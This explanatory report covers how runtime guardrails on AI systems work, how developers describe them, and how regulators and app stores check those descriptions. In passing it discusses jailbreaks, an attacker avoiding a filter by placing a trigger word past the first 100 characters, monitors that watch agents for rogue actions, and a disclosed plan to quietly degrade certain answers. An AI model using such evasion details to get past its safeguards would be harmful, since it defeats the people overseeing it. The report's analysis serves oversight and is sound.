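# Written descriptions of AI runtime guardrails: what makes them adequate and whether they predict behaviour

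## What runtime guardrails are and where developers describe them

A runtime guardrail is a mechanism that blocks, changes, limits or flags what a deployed AI system receives or does while the system is in use. Companies usually add guardrails to the language models they offer the public. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a paper on the theoretical limits of guardrails, lists the usual kinds: lists of banned phrases, classifiers (programs trained to recognise harmful content), a second model that checks whether an output is acceptable and, for models that run code or call other software, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run. All of these miss some harmful cases and stop some harmless ones. Developers can write their own guardrails or use ready-made ones. The ready-made ones in *guardscope* (2026), a paper about measuring which actions guardrails check,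 include Llama Guard, a model that screens content, and Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive data.

People outside the company can seldom inspect a product's guardrails, so regulators, app store reviewers and business customers learn about them mostly from what the developer has written. In this report, a "description" is any such written account, whatever document it appears in.

### Trained refusals, usage policies and tests

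When a chatbot declines a request, the model may have learned in training to decline, or a safeguard outside the model may have blocked the request. The user sees much the same thing either way, but testers can tell the difference by switching the outside safeguard off. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity group, describes such a test in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI gave the group several variants of its model GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. The system refused every request in a test about evading screening when the full production safeguards were on, but an early variant rarely refused when the outside classifiers were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. It was therefore true throughout that the system refused these requests in its production configurations, even though the early variant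 of the model had not learned to refuse them.

The distinction matters because a copy of the model includes its trained refusals but not the outside guardrails, which stay on the company's servers. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) concludes that fine-tuning (further training, often by someone other than the original developer) removes the controls inside a model, although controls on the platform around it can persist.

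The distinction between runtime guardrails and trained behaviour is not always clear. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse more cautiously for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A runtime signal about the account therefore triggers behaviour that the model learned in training. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. This definition covers both trained refusals and guardrails, so a reader who sees only the word "safeguards" cannot tell which the developer means.

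A usage policy tells people which uses are forbidden, but it doesn't block those uses by itself. It can also require customers to add safeguards. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, requires business customers who serve minors to apply additional safeguards, which those customers then have to build. A test before release measures a particular version of the system under particular settings and has no effect on later conversations.

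### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a user uploads a compiled program (the machine-readable form, without its source code) and asks a chatbot to find security holes in it. The user may be a defender or an attacker. The steps below are in a typical order, though real products merge some and skip others.

The service first looks up the account. It uses the login, any declared or estimated age, earlier violations and any special permissions to choose the rules for the session. A developer might write that the product is for adults only, as Anthropic does of claude.ai, its consumer chat service. That statement doesn't explain how the company checks users' ages. Permissions can be narrow. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a documentation page for developers, approval for one security programme covers only a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product.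 The same researcher may therefore get an answer in one workspace or product and an error in another.

The input filter comes next. It checks the user's message and attachment and decides whether to pass, block, redact or reroute them. In systems that act on a user's behalf, it also checks tool results and stored memories, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Some filters are simple, such as the blocklists and hash-matching that OpenAI listed among its guardrails in October 2025. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. The documentation for Triton AI, a service of the University of California San Diego, describes a filter that customers can run themselves. The customer's application sends the user's message and a written policy to a classifying model, which returns a violation flag and a category. The application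 must then do any blocking in its own code.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a more elaborate, two-stage filter for hacking requests. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The probe works while the model is running, so "input filter" is a loose name for it. A separate model then assesses whatever the probe flags as related to cybersecurity, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The outcome for the uploaded program depends on whether it is source code or compiled, because Fable 5.1's safeguards let users look for flaws in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more commonly an offensive technique. When a request is blocked, most interfaces give the user an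 answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A description that said only that the filter blocks harmful cyber requests would omit this substitution.

Suppose the user had sent source code and the message had passed. The service then adds its system instructions, or system prompt, which is standing text placed before the conversation. These instructions work only as far as the model follows them. A developer can describe this layer by publishing the mechanism itself, which is possible for hardly any other guardrail. Anthropic publishes its current and earlier system prompts, and the programmer Simon Willison compared the ones for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a new instruction against reproducing song lyrics.

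The model takes the whole prompt and produces a draft answer, a refusal or a request to use a tool. Trained refusals happen at this step, which developers usually describe by reporting the share of harmful requests that the model declined in a test.

An output filter checks the model's response and lets it through, cuts it off or replaces it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* notes that output filters take more time and computing power than input filters, because they must wait for the model's text and process more of it. Many services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter may act after the user has seen part of the answer. OpenAI warns some of its business customers that an error can arrive in the middle of a reply. A developer's statement that a filter "scans responses in real time" could therefore be true even if the filter acts after the user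 has read half the answer.

If the model proposes to run the program or open a network connection, another check permits the action, refuses it or refers it to a human. OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope, hold risky ones for human approval and "fail closed", which means refusing the action when the reviewing mechanism is unavailable. This is advice to other companies, so it doesn't show that any given product works that way. OpenAI is more definite about its own conduct, saying that it monitors all tool use in GPT-6 Astra's external deployment for signs of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that nobody intended or authorised.

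The next guardrail is logging, which stores the message, the answer and the filters' results so that staff or software can search them later. OpenAI counts such "offline detection" as a layer of its cyber protection, alongside trained refusals and classifiers. A developer might state how long it keeps the records and who may read them. Some business customers have an arrangement under which OpenAI retains no data, and for them it adds checks on individual requests, presumably because it has less to examine afterwards.

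Human reviewers check the cases that software has flagged and issue a warning, impose a suspension or take no action. According to OpenAI's page for developers, the company may suspend access to the model once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the customer has given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one person after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. Customers who think the decision is a mistake can appeal before a seven-day period ends.

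Users can report harmful answers or wrongful blocks, and the developer may correct a filter or retrain the model weeks later in response. A developer might write only that users can report a response, or it might also publish what it learned from the reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on the model's performance in cases that users had flagged.

### One model behind several sets of guardrails

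Most of these steps lie outside the model, so a company can vary them from product to product. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos for organisations it has vetted. It kept this arrangement for the next version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). A statement about what "the model" will do in biology can therefore be true only for vetted organisations.

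The same happens with less visible differences. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 both on claude.ai and through its API, the interface by which other companies' programs call the model:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests that got a harmless response | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless single requests that the model refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child-safety conversations that it handled appropriately throughout | 84% (±6) | 100% |

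Anthropic ran both sets of tests without its real-time probes, so the difference between the results comes essentially from the claude.ai system prompt. On the API, 5.33% of the harmful requests got a response that failed the test, about eleven times the 0.47% rate on the website. This ratio somewhat overstates the danger, because Anthropic graded strictly and many of the failing answers discouraged drug use while still giving procedural detail. But a company that builds a homework helper on the API starts from the API rate, so it would be making a false statement if it copied the claude.ai figure into its own description.

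The system card uses the name Fable 5.1 in two ways. Early on, it describes Fable 5.1 as the configuration that "has safeguards and matches the general-access user experience". In the chapter with these tests, the results for Fable 5.1 exclude the additional production safeguards. Anthropic states both openly, but anyone who quotes a figure from that chapter under the name Fable 5.1 alone will misreport what it measures.

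Outside researchers have found gaps of this sort too. In October 2025 Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, put the same 100 sensitive statements to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, once through the website and once through the API. An AI judge counted 18% of the website replies as moderated for each company, against 9% of Gemini's API replies and 13% of ChatGPT's. These percentages deserve little trust, because a separate classifier put the figures at 82% for the websites and 58% for the APIs, and the two AI judges agreed with the human annotators on moderation in fewer than half the cases. Both measures nonetheless found the websites stricter. The experiment cannot show which layer caused the difference, and according to Lipphardt and colleagues neither company disclosed one. OpenAI has since disclosed in its developer documentation that the cybersecurity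 safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, its coding product.

Developers also change guardrails without changing the model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. By August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A June description of which biology requests Fable 5 would refuse was therefore out of date within two months.

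### Provider, deployer and general-purpose AI model

European law draws the same line between the model and the product around it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of that part of the EU AI Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into a variety of systems. Adding an interface, which the Commission treats as a component of a system, typically results in an AI system. A provider is whoever develops a system or a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the industry, by contrast, the company that releases a model is ordinarily said to deploy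 it.

A software firm might build an advice chatbot on another company's model and sell it under its own brand to a bank. The company that trained the model is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that obligations can apply at both provider levels. A company that trains a model and also runs its own chatbot on it is the provider of both. In the bank example, none of the three companies can describe all the guardrails from first-hand knowledge. The model's provider knows what refusals it trained, the software firm knows its system prompt and filters, and the bank knows which customers it lets in.

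The Act also defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and even sales materials. The provider's own descriptions therefore help determine the system's purpose in law.

### The documents

Descriptions of guardrails turn up in many places, and each has its own writer, reader and purpose.

- In an app store submission, an app's developer tells reviewers at Apple or Google what the app does, so that they can decide whether to admit it.
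- The provider of a high-risk AI system compiles EU technical documentation, from which authorities can check that the system complies with the Act.
- The same provider writes instructions for use, which tell the deployer what the system is for and how to use it properly.
- The provider of a general-purpose AI model draws up separate EU documentation, which helps regulators to supervise the model and other companies to build on it.
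- In a model card, a short document published with a model, the developer informs prospective users and researchers about its uses, tests and limits.
- A system card is a longer report in which the developer accounts to the public for a model together with the product and safeguards around it; OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a safeguards chapter and a change log.
- Through a safety framework, a developer tells governments and the public in advance which risks will trigger which safeguards.
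- For an audit file, a company's managers describe its controls so that an auditor can test them and business customers can decide whether to trust the company.
- Usage policies and developer documentation tell customers what they may do with a model and what will happen if a guardrail stops them.

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that the public documents on this list have become part of how a leading model is held publicly accountable. The first system card for Claude Fable 5 supports this. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed a plan to subtly degrade answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the immediate outcry. Users knew about the guardrail because Anthropic had disclosed it; they would have had great trouble noticing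 it themselves, since a slightly worse answer looks like any other answer. Two days after publication, Anthropic noted in the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 that the earlier text had described the "initial version" of this safeguard. For many guardrails, the public's only source of information is a text like this, which the developer can revise within days. This raises the questions of what such a text must say and whether anyone can rely on it.

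## What a description must say for a reader to predict behaviour

A description of a guardrail can be complete, accurate or sufficient, and one that meets one of these standards may not meet the others. It is complete if it covers every item required by a given list or rule. It is accurate if it is true of the system in use and does not mislead by omission. It is sufficient if it tells a competent reader enough to predict what the system will do and to find out if the prediction is wrong.

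A description of a filter can be complete and accurate without being sufficient to predict what the filter will do. Suppose a form asks an app's developer whether the app filters messages, which harms the filter addresses and how users can complain. The developer truthfully answers, "Yes. The filter addresses hate speech, threats and fraud. Users can press Report." This answers every question, but a parent who reads it can't tell whether the app will stop a threat in Polish or one in a picture. Another developer might explain the filter in great detail but forget to say how users can complain. That answer would be incomplete, though sufficient as an account of the filter.

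A description can be inaccurate even when developers write carefully about their own system. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE, a guardrail they had built. CASCADE screens the text that passes between a language model and outside tools for malicious instructions. According to the published description, it computes a risk score for each request and blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold. They checked the records of a 5,000-request run and found that this rule had blocked 24 requests, all among the first 48. The description omitted that a calibration component had used different thresholds while it warmed up. The other 27 blocks came from an output filter that was mistakenly running on the first 100 characters of the input. Of those 27 requests, 23 were harmless, including a question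 about resetting a forgotten password.

The description included every item that a checklist of components, thresholds and decision rules would require, but it still contained errors. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could find them because the description was specific enough to check against records, and because they had kept a record of every decision. A vaguer sentence, such as "CASCADE blocks high-risk requests", would have passed the audit without helping a reader predict which requests the system blocks.

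### The facts a reader needs

A sufficient description has to name the harm, because "harmful content" could mean anything from swearing to bomb-making. Under its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI asks its staff for a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each to the safeguards against it and details how well those work. A reader of such a list can spot any harm that has no safeguard. The list also shows which harms the developer chose to include, which is useful because people disagree about what belongs there. When the US AI Safety Institute drafted guidance on misuse, the digital-rights group CDT (2024) wanted it to cover bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

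The reader also needs to know the guardrail's coverage, meaning the share of products, interfaces, languages, users and traffic to which it applies. Coverage can differ between a chatbot website and an API, and it can be incomplete within a single product. For example, CASCADE has an optional second stage in which a small language model reviews requests that the earlier stages found doubtful. In the audited run, this model received 1,628 of the 3,424 doubtful requests.

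A description should specify the trigger and the resulting action clearly enough for users to foresee them. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* does this fairly well. It lists offensive hacking techniques, laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms in biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking, and it warns that harmless technical work will sometimes set off the checks. A biologist who reads this can expect some trouble, but few would guess that asking "What is protein?" was enough to set off the checks, as a writer for Understanding AI found.

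What happens after a block depends partly on the customer. Anthropic tells its API customers to configure the switch to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, themselves. On its support site, Anthropic explains that a blocked user can edit the message and retry, or send it to a less capable model. Customers pay for the text so far if the block comes in the middle of an answer, but if it comes before any output, they pay only in certain categories, such as biology.

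Some guardrails can refer a case to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. The developer then has to explain how it counts referrals, because the error rates may depend almost entirely on that. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated that CASCADE without its AI reviewer catches 94.77% of malicious requests, with a false-positive rate of 11.70%, if a referral counts as stopping the request. If only an outright block counts, those figures fall to 0.80% and 1.51%. The system rarely blocks anything and refers 68.5% of all traffic to a human. At a minute per case, reviewing the referrals from 5,000 requests would take 57 hours. A referral prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time, so a reader needs to know who handles referrals and how fast.

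Error rates are of little use to a reader who doesn't know how they were measured. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of test items, how graders marked the answers and how uncertain the result is. A report of a guardrail test should include the same details. McCaslin and colleagues point out that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could follow it fully while describing a poor test, but readers would at least be able to see that the test was poor.

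The choice of test material can greatly change the result. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, examined 174 text-matching rules that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The rules missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a collection where earlier misses had led the developers to add new rules, but 52.9% in an outside collection about systems the rules did not target. CASCADE's results also depended on the test material. Two thirds of its test records were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the malicious wrappers contained telltale phrases such as "hidden instruction". On distinct texts without wrappers, counting referrals as catches, detection fell to 85.84% and the false-positive rate rose to 21.13%.

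A description should also state the guardrail's known limits, especially whether anyone tried to get past it. None of Yang's test actions came from an attacker who adapted to the rules. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

Finally, the description needs a version and a date, because behaviour can change. The protein question got a normal answer a few days later. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a test score for Fable 5 with its classifiers on can become outdated, since Anthropic can retune them at any time, while a score without them describes a product the public can't use. Even the version number can be misleading. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges in the experiment and received Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was one field in the technical record of each call.

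### "Our AI moderation blocks 95% of harmful content"

This fictional sentence resembles many real ones. Suppose it comes from a messaging service whose users send 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter covers 80% of both the harmful and the harmless messages. Of the messages that reach it, it catches 95% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| Messages per day | Harmful | Harmless |
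|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Never reach the filter | 200 | 199,800 |
| Reach the filter | 800 | 799,200 |
| Blocked | 760 | 7,992 |
| Checked and let through | 40 | 791,208 |

The service stops 760 of the 1,000 harmful messages, or 76%, and misses 240. Most of the misses are messages the filter never checks. Halving the filter's miss rate would stop 20 more harmful messages a day, while extending the existing filter to all traffic would stop 190 more. A reader who knows only the 95% figure can't work this out. The 80% figure could also overstate how well the service is protected, because people who send harmful messages may move to channels the filter doesn't cover. If half of the harmful messages went through those channels, the filter would stop 475, although it would still catch 95% of the harmful messages it checked.

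The sentence also leaves out the 7,992 harmless messages that the filter blocks. Only 8.7% of the blocked messages are harmful. The developer could still truthfully advertise the filter as "99% accurate", since it decides correctly on 99% of the messages it checks, even though a filter that blocked nothing would be right on 99.9% of them.

The false alarms outnumber the catches because harmful messages are rare. *StepShield* (2026), a study of guards that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour, includes a similar calculation. A pattern-matching guard caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the innocent ones. In a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue, which the paper treats as a realistic rate, only 9% of the guard's alerts were correct, compared with about 60% for an AI judge with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. At the messaging service's rate of one in a thousand, fewer than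 2% of the same judge's alerts would be correct. A developer who reports how often a guard's alerts are correct must therefore also report how common the harm was in the test.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose the developer adds a second filter that covers the same traffic and misses 10% of harmful messages, and the service blocks a message if either filter flags it. If the two filters' errors are independent, the second filter misses a tenth of the 40 harmful messages that got past the first, so four get through both, or 0.5% of the 800 covered. But if the second filter misses everything the first one misses, all 40 get through, or 5%. The service as a whole stops 79.6% of harmful messages in the first case and 76% in the second. It can't stop more than 80%, because 200 harmful messages never reach a filter. The second filter will also cause false alarms, and if it too wrongly blocks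 1% of harmless messages, the daily total of false alarms could nearly double.

Developers often describe several guardrails as "layers", an approach that engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates its appeal by comparing one safety technique that fails once in a hundred times with ten techniques that each fail once in ten. The single technique leaves a 1% risk, while the ten would all fail together once in ten billion times, but only if their failures are independent.

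Errors are often not independent, even between programs written separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two tests of this. Knight and Leveson studied ordinary software and found that programs people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. More recently, Nogueira and colleagues tested code from twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have given.

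Yang measured how often guardrails miss the same cases, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When a judge was paired with text-matching rules, both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. This near-independence did not hold on a further collection from a third party, where every layer missed most cases and the mixed pairs were only about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Yang also could not determine how much of the judges' overlap arose because some cases are hard for any guardrail to catch.

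Yang found that an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses, but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. A developer with such a stack could announce that it had cut its filter's misses by a fifth, even though the product would let through exactly the same test cases as before. For layered guardrails, the useful figure is therefore the miss rate of the whole combination on one set of cases.

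### A version that someone could check

For the service with one filter, the developer could replace its sentence with something like this:

> Since 1 November 2026, version 3.2 of our filter has checked English and Spanish text messages in our phone and web apps for threats and targeted harassment, as our policy defines them. The messages it checks make up about 80% of the total. The filter does not check images, voice notes or messages sent through our API. If it detects a violation, the app withholds the message and tells the sender, who can appeal. Staff answer appeals within 24 hours. In October we ran this version on 4,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless messages, which two people had labelled separately. It missed 5% of the harmful messages (95% confidence interval: 4.4% to 5.7%) and blocked 1% of the harmless ones. We estimate that it stops 76% of the threats and harassment on our service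 and wrongly blocks about 8,000 messages a day. It does worse on slang and on threats that a sender splits across several messages. We publish a dated note of every change.

This version is much longer, and less attractive in an advertisement. But an outsider with test accounts could send 200 plainly worded threats in English, and if 40 of them arrived, the stated miss rate of 5% would be in serious doubt. With the original sentence, the developer could reply that those messages weren't what it meant by harmful content, or that the tester had used the wrong app. The estimate of 76% is still hard to check from outside, because it depends on how many harmful messages people send in total. The developer can learn that only by having staff read a random sample of messages, including ones that no filter flagged. An auditor would want to see that sample and check whether it was large enough.

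### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute has published a template that can help developers of advanced models with this. The template, which it calls "lightweight", is a list of practical questions for developers to work through while assessing their safeguards. The questions draw on five principles, which the institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* presents as successive steps. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps for an imaginary developer and shows what the answers might look like.

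The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. The institute suggests taking an existing rule, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, and turning it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent this use. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

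Next, the developer lists its safeguards in a plan. The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system; access safeguards, which keep out people who would misuse it; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. Clymer and colleagues give an example of each. Classifiers check every request and response, immediately block whatever they classify as harmful and log the incident. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account. When someone discovers a jailbreak (a way of talking the model past its safeguards), the developer adds it to the training data and updates the models every 24 hours. A reader would learn a good deal from these entries, though the one on bans is weaker because it provides for suspending users who "repeatedly" make suspicious requests without specifying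 how many.

In the third step, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work. It can hire people to attack them, run them on existing sets of harmful requests or use software to search for weaknesses. The institute wants outsiders either to gather some of this evidence or to assess it. In the example, hired attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers they get for the time they spend. When the rules would require a ban, the developer lets the attackers continue so that the test isn't interrupted, and adds to their time score using a separate estimate of how long an attacker would need to get back in.

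The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make a good result obsolete. The imaginary developer keeps its attackers working after release and allows itself a month to correct a growing risk, though Clymer and colleagues say they chose that period arbitrarily as a placeholder. In the last step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough and writes a justification. Clymer and colleagues write theirs as a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. The institute recommends asking relevant outsiders to criticise the justification and publishing it, possibly with redactions.

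A developer that followed the five steps would produce most of the facts a reader needs about misuse. But the institute's summary doesn't mention false positives, so the 7,992 harmless messages could still go unreported. The steps also don't include a pass mark. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers still need to know what to measure and what threshold to set. It introduces the paper by Clymer and colleagues there as one possible answer. Until developers settle on thresholds, two of them could answer the same questions honestly and reach opposite conclusions about similar safeguards.

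### Whether detail helps attackers

The obvious objection is that a description that lets customers predict what a guardrail will do also lets attackers predict it. For example, anyone who knows that CASCADE's output filter reacts to the word "password" in the first 100 characters can avoid the filter by putting the word later. Industry has also objected to disclosure on broader grounds. In its response to the 2024 US draft guidance, BSA, a software trade association, supported transparency as a goal but argued that developers should be able to protect some information, such as test results and data sources. If developers could withhold all their test results, readers would be left with claims like the 95%.

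MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, takes nearly the opposite position on the same draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It wants documentation to be public by default, after an assessment of the risks of sharing it, and wants each document to specify its intended audience. Specifying the audience makes publication by default more practical, because a developer can then write a fuller version for readers it has reason to trust. The UK institute likewise accepts that developers need not share every sensitive detail with every party. As a safeguard for the public, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give any details it withholds to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in its own report.

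This reply seems to me to be sound for some facts and weaker for others.

 

Thresholds, exact trigger phrases and unrepaired weaknesses are very useful to attackers, and most customers don't need them. Security is a poor reason to hide miss rates, false-positive rates, response times and dates, which give attackers little help. Secrecy also protects less than it might seem to, because attackers can learn a lot by sending requests and seeing which ones are blocked. Anthropic evidently expects them to do this, since it charges for certain blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

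Gaps in coverage are the hardest details to decide whom to tell about. If a filter works badly in Turkish, publishing that fact shows attackers which language to use. Disclosing it only to regulators and auditors leaves out the companies that build on the model, and their customers. A school with Turkish-speaking pupils needs to know about the gap before it buys a homework helper, and an auditor's statement that the filter is adequate overall would not reveal it.

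## How app stores review developers' safety claims

Most phone apps reach the public through Apple's App Store or Google Play. The stores' reviewers are better placed to check a developer's safety claims than a school choosing a homework app, because they can try an app before anyone installs it and can require changes or reject it.

Suppose a small firm has built a chatbot that answers questions and edits users' photos. The firm rents the underlying model from a larger company and wants to offer the app in both stores.

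### The submission to Apple

The firm writes a public listing for customers and private notes for the reviewers, and Apple has binding rules for both. Under Apple's April 2026 *App Review Guidelines*, the firm must keep the listing up to date and make sure it accurately reflects the app's core experience. In the private notes, the firm must describe new features and product changes "with specificity". Apple rejects generic descriptions, so a note such as "improved safety" would probably fail. If the app needs a login, the firm must provide a demo account or demo mode and keep its servers running during the review.

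Rule 1.2 covers the guardrails themselves. It requires an app with user-generated content to have a way to filter objectionable material, a way for users to report it and get a timely response, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. The wording best fits posts and messages between people, but Apple also relied on this rule when it threatened to remove the chatbot Grok, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

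The firm can satisfy Rule 1.2 without telling Apple how many harmful pictures get past the filter. Apple is stricter about health apps. If an app measures something about the user's body, the developer must disclose the data and method behind any claim of accuracy, and Apple rejects the app if it can't validate them. Rule 1.2 doesn't require this for filters. The closest rule bans "unverifiable product claims" in an app's subtitle, which should exclude a subtitle like "the safest chatbot for children".

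The firm also cannot tell exactly what its filter has to stop. Apple's examples of objectionable content range from pornography to material that is "just plain creepy", and it explains what it will reject by quoting a Supreme Court justice, "I'll know it when I see it". This lets Apple act against harms nobody foresaw, but two reviewers could disagree about the same picture.

The firm rents its model from another company, so users' photographs go to that company. Cult of Mac reported that Apple's rules now name AI services and require an app to get the user's permission before sharing personal data with them. That rule protects the user's privacy but does not restrict what the chatbot produces.

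In the EU and Japan, developers can distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store. Apple still checks these apps, but through a narrower process called notarisation, which applies fewer rules. In the April text, Apple's rules on accurate listings, hidden features and honest age ratings still cover them, but its general duty to filter user content doesn't.

### The submission to Google

Google has a separate, binding policy for generative AI, *AI-Generated Content*. An app that generates content must prevent its model from producing anything that Google Play restricts, such as content that facilitates child abuse. It must also let users report offensive content to the developer without leaving the app.

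Google explains that the policy covers chatbots in which conversation is a central feature, image generators, and apps that create voice or video recordings of real people. The firm's app falls into two of these categories. The policy doesn't cover apps that only summarise documents or productivity apps that add AI to an existing feature, such as an email app that suggests drafts. Google's examples of violations include sexual deepfakes made without consent, recordings that help scammers, deceptive election content and malicious code.

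The duty to prevent restricted content is much harder to check than the reporting duty, which a reviewer can check in a minute by looking for the reporting button. Read literally, the prevention duty requires a miss rate of zero. No guardrail achieves that, so Google has to decide how many failures it will tolerate, and the policy doesn't give a number. Google also doesn't require developers to act on the reports they receive, since it writes only that they "should" use them to improve their filtering.

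Google's other guidance is not binding. *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* suggests filters and classifiers for both inputs and outputs, and refers developers to published guides on safety testing. In June 2024 Google also recommended that developers document their tests of generative AI apps, because "we may ask to review it in the future", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google Play recommends devs document their gen AI app testing*. Nothing else that either store asks for comes as close to evidence that a guardrail works. But Google did not state how many tests it expected or what result would be good enough, and its current page of best practices doesn't repeat the recommendation.

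Google also said in 2024 that it uses language models to check the text of app submissions and flag possible problems, such as sexual content or hate speech, for its staff to examine. This helps Google find apps whose own materials reveal a problem. Google said it would remove an app that its developer promotes for an inappropriate use, and it asked developers to check their advertisements on every platform.

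### What reviewers can't see

The model and most of its guardrails run on servers, so the firm can change them without sending the store a new version of the app. Apple requires developers to describe product changes, but this doesn't help much because they write those notes when they submit something. The firm could pass review in March and switch to a cheaper model with weaker refusals in April, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone.

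Some developers intend to deceive. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains. Many of the apps claimed to be everyday services, such as language tutors or workout coaches, but could also turn users' photographs into explicit images. After being downloaded, an app sent details such as the user's location and language to a server, which determined whether the app showed its explicit version. A researcher who analysed the code couldn't find a clear list of triggers, but arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms seemed to be one. A reviewer who opened the app directly might therefore have seen only a language tutor, even in a long test.

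Apple responded to such apps in October 2026 by extending rule 1.2 to cover intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones, and adding rule 2.5.19 against apps that misstate their purpose during review and reveal a harmful feature afterwards. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that developers who break the new rule risk expulsion from Apple's developer programme as well as removal of the app. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that developers risk removal under rule 1.2 if they fail to correct a violation after Apple notifies them.

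Critics doubt that this changes much. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, says Apple's policies already prohibited these apps. Sherman works for UltraViolet, a group that campaigns against the stores on this issue, but Apple's announcement confirms that both pornographic apps and hidden features were already prohibited. The April guidelines also threatened expulsion for anyone who tried to trick the review process. Tsai makes the more basic objection that App Review can't defend against an app that changes after approval. I think Tsai is right about a single review before release. A store could do better by retesting apps later, from ordinary accounts and through the developers' own advertisements, and the rules don't prevent this.

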